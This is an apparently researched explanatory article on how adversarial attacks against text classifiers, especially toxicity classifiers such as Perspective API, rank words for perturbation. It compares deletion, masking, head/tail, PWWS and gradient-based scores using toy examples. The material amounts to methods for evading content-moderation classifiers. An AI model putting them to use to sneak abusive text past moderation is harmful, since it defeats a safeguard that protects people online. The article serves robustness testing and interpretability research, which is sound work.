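# Finding the words to perturb: how attacks on text classifiers rank words by importance, and whether the top-ranked words in toxic text are the offensive ones

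## Why attacks rank words, and what "important" can mean

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as toxic or non-toxic. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make the classifier return the wrong label by altering the text slightly, while people still understand it the same way. Researchers run such attacks largely to measure robustness, meaning how reliably a classifier keeps the right label when a text changes slightly. Many attacks rank the words of the text by importance and then change them in that order, starting with the most important. Whether the top-ranked words in toxic text are the insults depends partly on the classifier and partly on what "important" means, and researchers have used that word for several different things.

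### What a toxicity classifier takes in and gives out

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Users send it a short text and get back a number between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes, including toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation.

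The user picks a threshold to turn the score into a label. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and criticises the habit of picking thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc, often without reporting them. The score also has no fixed real-world meaning, so 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. An attack counts as successful when it pushes the score across the threshold, so the number of successes depends on which threshold the user picked.

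Perspective scores a text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so the score depends only on the words. Hartmann and colleagues note that the system scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult after that point has no effect on the result.

The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The alternatives include Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions; OpenAI's moderation endpoint; and Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, downloadable language models that take a written policy along with the text. An attack can treat them all alike, because each takes in text and returns a label, sometimes with scores. The one under attack is called the target classifier.

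### The four parts of an attack

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such inputs as ordinary examples with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes the model confidently give a wrong answer.

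When an attack replaces a word in a text, a reader can always see the change. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) gives a mild example. Its classifier correctly labels "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but the label becomes non-toxic when "observations" is changed to "terms". The new sentence means something slightly different, but it is still an insult and still contains the word "imbeciles".

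*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements published attacks, breaks every attack into four parts. The goal is the result the attacker wants, either any wrong label or one particular wrong label. With only two labels, these are the same. The allowed changes (the library's term is "transformation") are the edits the attacker may make, such as swapping in a synonym or misspelling a word. The constraints rule out edits that change the text too much. The search decides which of the remaining altered texts to try, and in what order. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same scheme and treats each attack as a constrained search problem. Word importance ranking is part of the search, and eight of the 16 attacks in the library use it.

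A high success rate can result as much from an attack's lax constraints as from a weak classifier. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) sorts these constraints into four kinds and illustrates each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. "Winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, "I compares thee" the one on grammar, a string of typos the one on overlap with the original spelling, and "Am I gonna compare thee" the one on arousing suspicion. The paper then tightens the constraints of TextFooler, a widely used synonym-swapping attack, until human judges agree that the meaning survives. With the search method unchanged, the success rate falls from over 80% to under 20%.

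An attack on a toxicity classifier is worthwhile only if it preserves the text's meaning. Deleting the insults can produce a non-toxic label, but that label is correct because the text is no longer insulting.

### Why the search needs a ranking

Suppose a text has W words and the attacker has T acceptable substitutes for each. Every word can stay as it is or take one of its T substitutes, which makes T + 1 options per word. The options multiply across the text, and one of the combinations is the original. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the resulting number of altered texts:

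(T + 1)^W − 1

A comment of 20 words with ten substitutes each has 11^20 − 1 altered versions, or about 6.7 × 10^20. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. At that rate, trying all of them would take about 3.7 billion years.

Ranking lets the attacker work through the words one at a time, so the query counts for each word are added instead of multiplied. If scoring a word takes one query (one text sent to the target classifier), the attacker uses W queries for the ranking and then at most T queries on each word in turn. The total is about W + W·T, or 20 + 200 = 220 for the same comment. This number grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the number for a search that reconsiders every word after each change grows with the square of the length.

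Ranking words helps an attack only if a few words carry most of the influence. If every word counted equally, any order would work as well as any other. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TextFooler, reports observing that only some key words act as influential signals for its target models.

The procedure is greedy, meaning the attacker takes the best available step each time and never goes back. Details differ between attacks, but the basic steps are as follows.

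1. The attacker sends the original text to the target classifier and notes the label and its probability.
2. The attacker gives each word an importance score, for example by seeing how far the probability falls when the word is missing.
3. The attacker sorts the words by score, highest first, and usually drops words such as "the" and "when".
4. Starting with the top word, the attacker lists its substitutes, discards those that break a constraint, and queries the classifier with each of the rest.
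5. If a substitute flips the label, the attack has succeeded and stops. If none does, the attacker keeps the one that lowers the original label's probability most and moves on to the next word.
6. If the words or the permitted queries run out first, the attack has failed.

In practice, an attack usually makes far fewer queries than the maximum. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, a language model they had trained to classify movie reviews averaging 20 words. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word, so the maximum for a 20-word review is 1,020 queries. The average was 166, because the constraints rule out many synonyms and the attack stops once it succeeds.

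The drawback, as Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA*, is that a greedy search commits to each change before moving to the next position, so it can miss combinations that would have worked. If a greedy attack fails on a text in a robustness test, the text may still be vulnerable, because the attack followed only one path through a very large number of possible combinations.

### Access, cost and success

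The information an attacker can use to rank words depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees everything, including the model's parameters. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) note in *TEXTBUGGER* that white-box attacks can expose a model's worst-case weaknesses. They tested their own attack on toxic content detection, among other tasks. With score access, the attacker sees only the probabilities returned for each query, and with label-only access, only the final label. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), like much of the literature, calls these two settings "soft-label" and "hard-label".

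Guo and colleagues call label-only attacks more practical because most commercial services return no confidence scores. Some toxicity classifiers do return them. Perspective does so by design, and so did the abusive-content classifier from ParallelDots, a commercial text-analysis service, when Li and colleagues examined it. Someone testing their own classifier has white-box access anyway, and can choose to give up some of it to imitate an outsider.

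Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it makes. Services charge for use or limit it, and sending many near-identical texts may expose the attacker, so researchers often cap the number of queries. Liang and colleagues compare attacks at 100 queries per text, which would restrict the procedure above. Ranking the words of the 20-word comment would use 20 queries and leave enough to try all ten substitutes for eight words. Ranking a 100-word comment would use all 100 queries, leaving none for trying substitutes.

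Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label an attack changes. In the movie-review test, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of about 87%. Accuracy after an attack is easy to misread because it depends on which texts go into the average. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that a white-box attack reduced the accuracy of four toxicity classifiers to between 0.06% and 0.21%, but those figures cover only texts on which the attack had already worked. The share of all attacked texts on which it worked is much more informative. That share was between 33% and 69% of the 7,400 texts they attacked for each classifier, which is still a serious weakness.

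The share of words changed is the number of positions where the altered text has a different word, divided by the number of words in the text. For the sentence about imbeciles, it is one in nine, or 11%. TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words in the movie reviews. Success rates mean little without this figure, since an attacker who may rewrite half the text has a far easier job.

### Three questions behind one word

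People who call a word important to a classifier's decision may mean that the model relies on it, that changing it alone would flip the label, or that a reader finds it offensive.

A classifier can rely on a word in two senses, which a single importance score does not distinguish. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) separates them. A word is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that the prediction holds as long as the word stays, whatever happens to the rest of the text. In the paper's example from hate speech detection, "I hate women", a perfect classifier would treat "women" as fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It would not treat "women" as sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

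Which single change would flip the label depends on the available substitutes as well as on which words the model needs. A model may rely heavily on a word that an attacker can't exploit because it has no acceptable substitute. A change can also work for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Morris and colleagues show a sentiment classifier that moves from negative to positive when "film" becomes "films" in a review telling people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, though nobody would pick out "film" as the word that makes the review negative. A flip also doesn't prove that the model ignored the other words. In the sentence about imbeciles, the classifier may well have given "imbeciles" a great deal of weight and still been close enough to the threshold for "observations" to tip it.

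People can judge whether a word is offensive without any classifier. A word's offensiveness gets confused with how much the classifier relies on it because a ranking with the insults on top looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. On that view, a ranking that puts a harmless word first may accurately describe a badly trained classifier, and agreement with a reader's list of insults is no evidence that a ranking is faithful.

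### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes these differences easier to see. The one below is invented, and nobody has trained or deployed it. It handles the text "those people are stupid idiots" and computes a logit, a raw score that can be any number:

z = −2 + p + 4·(1 − (1 − s)(1 − i))

Here p, s and i are each 1 if "people", "stupid" and "idiots", respectively, are present, and 0 otherwise. The toxicity probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the label is toxic when that exceeds 0.5, which happens when z is above zero. For the full text, z = −2 + 1 + 4 = 3, so the probability is 0.953.

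The expression in the outer brackets equals 1 if at least one of the insults is present and 0 if neither is, so a text gets the same 4 points for one insult as for both. "People" adds one point although it insults nobody. Real classifiers can also count inoffensive words toward toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic simply because it names an identity.

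The three questions have different answers here. The toy classifier relies mostly on the pair of insults and slightly on "people". Removing any single word leaves z at 2 or above, so the label stays the same. Removing both insults flips the label, lowering z to −1 and the probability to 0.269. A reader would mark "stupid" and "idiots" as offensive, but not "people".

It is hard to express this in a list with one number per word. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such lists rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. In the toy example, "stupid" adds 4 points when "idiots" is absent and none when it is present.

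## Importance as the effect of removing a word

The simplest way to find out how much a word affects a classifier is to remove it and query the classifier again. This requires access only to the classifier's scores, and several of the best-known attacks rank words this way or by a close variant. These variants can rank the same words quite differently.

### Deleting a word and masking it

Let F_y(X) be the probability that the target classifier gives to label y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If y is the label of the full text, the deletion score of w is

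F_y(X) − F_y(X∖w)

A word's score is positive if removing it lowers the label's probability and negative if removing it raises that probability, as removing "thanks" from a rude comment might do for the toxic label. In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues score every word before excluding the very common ones, so the attack uses some queries on words it will never change.

The masking score is the same subtraction with a placeholder left in the word's position:

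F_y(X) − F_y(X with w replaced by a placeholder)

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) uses this score in DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. A derivative would give the effect of a small change to a word, but an attacker who can't see inside the classifier can't compute it, so DeepWordBug measures the effect of actually replacing the word. There are far too many possible replacements to try, so it replaces every word with the "unknown" token, which a classifier with a fixed dictionary uses for words not in it. Using the same replacement each time also makes the comparison between words fair.

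Masking a word as unknown suits DeepWordBug particularly well because DeepWordBug attacks by misspelling words. A classifier with a fixed dictionary reads most misspellings as unknown, so a word's masking score usually equals the drop in probability that misspelling it will cause. A classifier such as BERT, which builds words from smaller pieces, does not treat a misspelled word as unknown, so the score only roughly predicts the drop.

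Deletion and masking disturb the text in different ways. Deleting "are" from "those people are stupid idiots" breaks the grammar and moves every later word up one position, so some of the change in probability may come from the damaged sentence rather than the loss of "are". Masking keeps the other words in place but inserts a symbol that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data for the task. Papers do not always distinguish the two methods. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) follows TextFooler's calculation but replaces the word with "[oov]", for "out of vocabulary", where TextFooler deletes it.

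### When deletion flips the label

Sometimes deleting a single word is enough to change the label from y to some other label y′. TextFooler then adds a second term to the score:

(F_y(X) − F_y(X∖w)) + (F_y′(X∖w) − F_y′(X))

The first bracket is the fall in the old label's probability, and the second is the rise in the new label's. The second bracket can change the ranking when there are three or more labels. Suppose a news classifier gives "world" a probability of 0.80 and "sport" and "business" 0.10 each. Deleting one word changes these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the label stays the same and the word scores 0.40. Deleting another changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The probability of "world" has fallen by only 0.35, but that of "sport" has risen by 0.40 and made it the new label, so this word scores 0.75 and ranks higher.

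If a classifier has only two labels, such as toxic and non-toxic, the term doesn't change the order, and plain deletion ranks the words the same way. One label gains whatever probability the other loses, so the second bracket equals the first, and the score doubles for a word that flips the label. But that word already ranked above every word that doesn't flip the label, because removing it lowers the old label's probability further.

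The signs matter, and later papers copy them inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues print them as in the original. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, say that they follow TextFooler but reverse the second bracket, printing it as F_y′(X) − F_y′(X∖w). With two labels, the brackets then cancel, so a word whose removal flips the label scores zero and ranks below one whose removal only slightly lowers the toxic probability. This may just be a misprint, but anyone who programs the attack from that formula will rank the strongest words near the bottom.

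### Words that cover for each other

Correct signs don't solve the problem of redundancy, where either of two words is enough to produce the same effect. In the toy classifier from the previous section, either insult alone adds the full 4 points, so deleting only one of them leaves the toxicity probability of "those people are stupid idiots" unchanged. Deleting both lowers it by 0.684. Deleting "people" lowers it by 0.072, so "people" is the only word with a deletion score above zero and ranks first, even though it is harmless.

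This can make an attack fail. Suppose the toy classifier recognises only those exact words, so that "silly" and "fools" earn no points. TextFooler starts with "people" and replaces it with a synonym, which lowers the probability to 0.881. It then tries "silly" for "stupid", which changes nothing. TextFooler keeps a substitute only if the probability falls, so "stupid" stays. The same happens with "idiots", and the attack has no words left to try. A tester would record a successful defence, although replacing both insults would flip the label. In a real classifier the effect of a single insult is rarely exactly zero, and an attack may keep a change that helps only slightly. Even so, when an abusive comment contains several insults, each of them can get a low score.

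The opposite case is a pair of words that offend only together, such as "goldfish" and "brains" in "those people have goldfish brains". Suppose the classifier gives its 4 points only when both are present. Deleting either word or both then removes all 4 points and lowers the probability by 0.684, so each word gets full credit for their joint effect. This helps an attacker, who needs to change only one of them, but it would mislead someone who took the scores as a list of offensive words, since neither word is an insult on its own.

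Trained models also show interactions like these. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words one at a time from a question about which company had won a free advertisement, and recomputed the deletion scores at each step. "Advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed only the word with the lowest score.

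One remedy is to score the words again after every change. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) does this with the masking score. If the attack works through every word in a text of W words, scoring takes W + (W − 1) + … + 1 = W(W + 1)/2 queries. A 20-word comment then takes 210 queries, instead of 20 when the words are scored only once, and a 200-word comment takes 20,100. The attack is white-box, so the attacker can run the model as often as they like, but an outsider paying for each query could not afford this on long texts.

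Scoring the words again after a replacement helps the attacker find the second insult, but not the first. In the toy example, both insults still score zero after the attacker replaces "people". If the attacker then changes one insult, the other's score jumps to 0.762.

If a comment contains two interchangeable insults, deleting words in pairs finds them. A text of W words has W(W − 1)/2 pairs, which means 190 queries for 20 words and 19,900 for 200. If the comment contains three interchangeable insults, deleting any pair leaves at least one in the text, so the attacker has to try triples, and a 20-word text has 1,140 of those.

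### Scores from the beginning and end of a text

DeepWordBug includes two other scores that happen to deal with some redundancy, although Gao and colleagues designed them for a different reason. Their targets included recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word after another. The head score of a word is the change in probability when the network reads that word, given only the words before it. For the i-th word of a text with n words, it is

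F_y(w_1 … w_i) − F_y(w_1 … w_(i−1))

A recurrent network can supply all the head scores in a single pass. The drawback is that they ignore everything that comes later, so Gao and colleagues add a tail score, which uses only the word and what follows it:

F_y(w_i … w_n) − F_y(w_(i+1) … w_n)

The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a number the attacker chooses. With λ = 1, the toy classifier gives these results:

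| Word | Deletion | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| those | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| people | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stupid | 0 | 0.684 | 0 | 0.684 |
| idiots | 0 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

The insults now rank highest. The head score measures "stupid" before "idiots" appears, and the tail score measures "idiots" after "stupid" is gone, so neither insult masks the other's effect. An attacker who can only query the classifier needs about 2n queries for this, far fewer than for deleting pairs. The method fails with three interchangeable insults because the middle one is scored with the first still present and then with the third still present, so it gets zero both times.

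Published code for these scores is worth checking before use. In OpenAttack, a software library of attacks on text classifiers, the head and tail options discard the sign of each difference, and the tail option assigns each word's score to the word after it. The attack then tries words in ascending order of score. This order is correct for the default masking option, which stores the probability that remains after masking, so the most important word has the lowest score. But the head and tail options store the size of the change, so the attack starts with the words recorded as changing the output least. A robustness test with those settings would probably make a classifier look safer than it is.

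### Ranking sentences before words

In a long text, even deleting one word at a time takes many queries. TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, reduces the number by first narrowing the search to a few sentences. When it has access to the classifier's scores, it works as follows.

1. It splits the text into sentences and sends each one to the classifier alone.
2. It discards the sentences that do not get the same label as the full text.
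3. It sorts the rest by the probability of that label, highest first.
4. It takes the sentences in that order, ranks the words in each by deletion score and starts changing them.

Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review or comment state facts, and that the opinion usually depends on a few sentences. Suppose a 200-word comment has ten sentences of equal length, and only one is toxic by itself. TextBugger needs ten queries for the sentences and 20 for the words in the toxic one, while deleting every word in turn would take 200 queries.

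The first step ranks a sentence high if that sentence alone is enough to produce the label, while the second ranks a word high if removing it lowers the classifier's confidence in the label. The first step can therefore discard an insult that spans several sentences. In "I would like to compare you to a brick. The brick is cleverer", a classifier might well label each sentence harmless and the whole comment toxic. TextBugger would then discard both sentences and have no words left to perturb.

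### Weighting a word by its best substitute

All of these scores measure the effect of losing a word, but an attacker has to put something in its place. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, build that into the ranking. Their attack, PWWS, first computes the masking score S_i of each word. It then tries all of the word's synonyms in the original text and records ΔP_i, the fall in probability from the best one. The words' final order depends on

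H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i

The softmax function turns the masking scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

H combines the classifier's reliance on a word with how easily an attacker can exploit it, and the second factor usually counts for more. Masking scores are differences between probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, and a word whose masking removes a probability of almost 1 gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of a word whose masking has no effect. ΔP, however, can be a hundred times larger for one word than for another. A word with a masking score of 0.6 whose best synonym lowers the probability by 0.1 ranks well below a word with a masking score of 0.1 whose best synonym lowers it by 0.3, even though masking the first word lowers the probability much more. This order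 is sensible for an attack, but it is less informative about what the classifier relies on than the masking scores alone.

PWWS also has to make all its synonym queries before it changes any words, while TextFooler tries synonyms only for the words it reaches. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, PWWS averaged 285 queries per text on short movie reviews and 3,287 on long ones, compared with 114 and 537 for TextFooler. The attacks also take their synonyms from different sources, so the ranking isn't the only reason for the difference.

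On the toy text, PWWS would succeed where TextFooler fails. It still ranks "people" first, because no single synonym for either insult lowers the probability. But it makes each planned replacement in turn even if the previous one didn't help, so it eventually changes both insults and flips the label. Whether redundancy protects a classifier therefore depends on how the attack makes its replacements as well as on how it ranks the words.

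### Texts unlike anything in training

A more general objection to removing words is that the classifier learned from whole texts, so its output for a text with words missing may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. Experiments by Feng and colleagues are the best-known evidence that models behave strangely on such inputs.

They used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. They estimated each word's importance from gradients, which is faster than deleting each word in turn and, they report, picked the same words for removal. To get the shortest possible inputs, they followed up to five candidate removals at a time. They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.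 They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

The models' answers stayed the same even when the inputs were reduced to an average of 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for the sentences. In one case, reducing the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" raised the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then gave 200 examples from each task to crowd workers. Some workers saw the originals and others saw the reduced versions. On questions about a paragraph, the workers' score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100. On questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. For sentence pairs where the second followed from the first, it fell from 76.4% to 27.7%, but it hardly changed for pairs where the second neither followed from nor contradicted the first. The workers also compared each reduced text with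 one of the same length made by removing words at random. They preferred the reduced version 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task, so the words the procedure kept looked little better than a random selection.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense, so their confidence stayed high when the information disappeared. A score based on a fall in confidence will then miss words a reader would consider essential. A second model gave the same answer to 81.3% of a sample of the reduced sentences, so the problem wasn't confined to one model.

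These results count against some importance scores more than others. A deletion score compares the full text with a version missing one word, whereas Feng and colleagues removed nearly everything. DeepWordBug's head and tail scores are closer to their experiment because they rely on fragments that can be as short as a word or two. Toxic text also differs from a question about a paragraph, since "idiots" alone is still an understandable, rude comment, while "did" alone is useless as a question. Feng and colleagues mention similar results for sentiment analysis, which is nearer to toxicity detection, but they tested people only on the three main tasks.

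A surprising score is sometimes correct. In one example, a paragraph named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. "Broncos" was the lowest-scoring word in the question, and the model answered with the same confidence without it. Feng and colleagues point out that the fault here lies with the model. The low score showed that the model was not using the team's name.

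Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a more precise reason for concern in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They imagine training BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then computing masking scores. With its only word masked, every text becomes the same placeholder, so every score depends on the model's output for that placeholder. The training data contained no such input, so the output comes largely from the model's random starting values and other settings. A large part of each score therefore doesn't reflect what the model learned, which is what people expect an importance score to show.

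Where the output came from matters less to an attacker than whether the score change from removing a word predicts the change from replacing it with a synonym. If the missing word's absence distorted every score towards non-toxic by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking suffers only if the distortion varies from word to word. Deletion can easily cause this variation, because removing a verb damages a sentence more than removing an adjective.

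### Making the gaps more natural

One response is to remove words in a way that disturbs the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, using the same selection for each method, and measured how far accuracy fell. Replacing words with the mask token did well, and so did blocking the model's attention to them. BERT learned general patterns of language by filling in masked words, so its training text already contained masks. When RoBERTa classified movie reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method. These results favour masking over deletion for ranking words in models of this type, although a ranking removes one word at a time and the test removed at least a fifth of the text.

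They also trained new models by adding a copy of every training text that had the same label but kept only 5% to 50% of the words. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and most of the differences between the removal methods disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points.

Feng and colleagues' own remedy was to train their models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs. This lengthened the shortest version of a question that preserved the model's answer about a paragraph from 2.3 words to 5.0, without hurting accuracy. The other method, which teaches a model to keep its label when words are missing, would produce different deletion scores for the same text, and it isn't obvious which would be right. Either way, the scores describe the retrained model. A tester who wants to know about a classifier already in use would change it by retraining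 it, and an outside attacker can't retrain it at all.

Another option is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly stand there. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) does this by asking BERT how likely each word v is in the empty position and averaging the classifier's output over the candidates:

F_y(X∖w) ≈ Σ_v p(v | X∖w) · F_y(X with v in place of w)

This keeps the text fluent but requires one query per candidate for each word. *Double Trouble* (2021) limited the candidates to the ten most likely and got about the same score on a standard measure of explanation quality (0.473 against 0.478, where lower is better). A 20-word comment still requires 200 queries.

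The formula can underestimate the importance of offensive words. BERT may well assign the highest probability to the original word. If that probability is 0.9, then 90% of the average comes from the unchanged text, and the word's score can't exceed 0.1 however much the classifier relies on it. After "you stupid", BERT may also predict other insults, which keep the text toxic and the score low. In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, this kind of averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. They filled many gaps at once, so BERT generated much of the classifier's input.

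In the most recent test, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the model unchanged and correct its output. The correction multiplies the raw scores by a fixed matrix and adds a constant to each, with both chosen so that predictions for incomplete inputs match those for complete ones. They tried it on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the questions, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and replaced up to 90% of the words with "UNKWORDS". They measured the distortion with a statistic that compares how often the model chose each label with and without gaps, and is zero when nothing has shifted. The correction often did better than retraining. Retraining left a shift of 0.17 and 0.15 on the two sets of exam questions, but 0.03 or less on three sets of medical images.

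This is good evidence that a correction that takes little compute can remove an overall tilt towards one label. It is weaker evidence about ranking words, because Sridhar and colleagues' results on the quality of explanations come from brain scans. For a toxicity classifier that returns a single score, the correction can't improve a ranking made by masking words. Every text being compared has exactly one word missing, so they all get the same correction, and the words stay in the same order as long as that correction keeps higher scores above lower ones.

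## Importance as sensitivity to small changes: gradients and attention

Ranking words by removing them requires a query for each word and gives the classifier texts with gaps. An attacker with white-box access can leave the text whole and calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each word. This calculation produces a gradient, which attackers turn into an importance score in several ways. The attention weights in many modern classifiers can also serve as importance scores, though researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they explain a prediction.

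### What a gradient measures

A neural network calculates with numbers, so it first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers (usually hundreds) that represents the word. Changing one of these numbers slightly changes the output slightly, and the derivative is the change in the output divided by the change in the number. If adding 0.001 to one number raises the toxicity logit by 0.003, the derivative is about 3. The gradient with respect to the word's embedding is the list of these derivatives, one for each number.

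A program can calculate all the derivatives together, which is much faster than finding each one by trial. It runs the text through the network once and stores the result of every step. It then works backwards from the output, using the known derivative of each step to calculate how the output depends on the numbers that went into that step. All the words feed into the same later steps, so the backward pass does the work for those steps only once and yields the gradients for every word. One pass is enough however many words the comment has, while deletion scores take one query per word.

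This saving is why Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, turned to gradients. They began with a deletion score but found it too slow for texts of several paragraphs. They approximated it with

C(w) = −∂J/∂w

where J is the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. If slightly more of a word would lower the loss, the word supports the label, and the minus sign makes its score positive. "Slightly more of a word" is a meaningful change here because their features were word counts.

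### Four scores from the same gradient

With embeddings, each word has a whole list of derivatives, and a ranking needs one number. Let e be a word's embedding and g the gradient with respect to it. The commonest choice is the length of the gradient, or its norm:

‖g‖ = √(g_1² + g_2² + …)

The gradient's norm measures how fast the output changes when the embedding moves in the most effective direction. It is never negative, so a word that supports the label and a word that counts against it can get the same score. Yoo and colleagues include ranking by the norm of the loss gradient among the methods they compare. *One Word is Enough* (2026) uses the square of this norm, which gives the same order, to choose which word to replace when attacking models that rank search results.

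A second score multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

g · e = g_1e_1 + g_2e_2 + …

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that this is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Such an estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. The score is therefore a quick estimate of a deletion score, as long as a list of zeros is a fair stand-in for a missing word.

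The white-box version of TextBugger uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with an entry for each combination of word and label. A word's score is the entry for the predicted label y:

C(x_i) = ∂F_y/∂x_i

Li and colleagues sort the words by this value as if it were a single number. But when x_i is an embedding, the value is a list of numbers, and they don't specify how to reduce it to one in their description of the method. Anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose between the norm, the mean and other options, which can rank the words very differently.

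The fourth score comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018), an attack that originally swapped single characters. It estimates the effect of replacing one particular token with another:

(e_new − e_old) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the chosen token's position and 0 everywhere else. They estimate the change in loss from swapping a for b as ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. The two formulas agree for a model that looks up embeddings, because the derivative with respect to x_b is e_b · g.

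One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible word swap. A 20-word comment has about 600,000 possible swaps if the vocabulary is 30,000 words. Most would change the meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and an embedding similarity to it above 0.8, and they did not replace words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a movie-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

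The norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word before the attacker picks a substitute. HotFlip's estimate depends on the substitute, so the two can rank words differently. The invented example below uses two-dimensional embeddings for three words of "you silly old goose". The gradients are of the toxicity logit, so an attacker wants a swap with a negative estimate.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Gradient × embedding | Substitute | Estimated effect of swap |
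|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silly | (2, 1) | (3, −4) | 5 | 2 | daft (2.4, 1.3) | 0 |
| old | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3 | elderly (0.5, 1.5) | −1 |
| goose | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | duck (2.9, 1.5) | −0.2 |

Each score ranks a different word first. "Silly" has the largest norm, but moving to "daft" adds 0.4 to the first number and 0.3 to the second, and the effects cancel (3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0). "Old" has the smallest norm but the most useful substitute. An attacker who ranks by norm would start with "silly" and waste the first queries. HotFlip's score is only an estimate, because it assumes a constant slope and a new word can be far from the old one.

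### Words in several pieces

BERT builds uncommon words from several pieces, each with its own embedding and gradient, so an attack that changes whole words has to combine the pieces' gradients. Yoo and colleagues average over a word's pieces. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), a method for detecting altered texts, adds up the norms so that a word made of more pieces can contribute more.

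Adding the norms of a word's pieces can produce a different ranking from averaging them. Suppose "numbskulls" splits into three pieces with norms of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while "people" is a single piece with a norm of 0.6. Adding gives "numbskulls" a score of 1.2, which ranks it above "people", but averaging gives it 0.4, which ranks it below. Rare and misspelled words tend to split into more pieces, so adding will probably rank unusual insults higher than averaging does.

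### Where the slope is zero

A gradient describes the classifier's output only for inputs very close to the text. If the output has levelled off there (saturation), a word's gradient is zero however much the word contributed to reaching that level.

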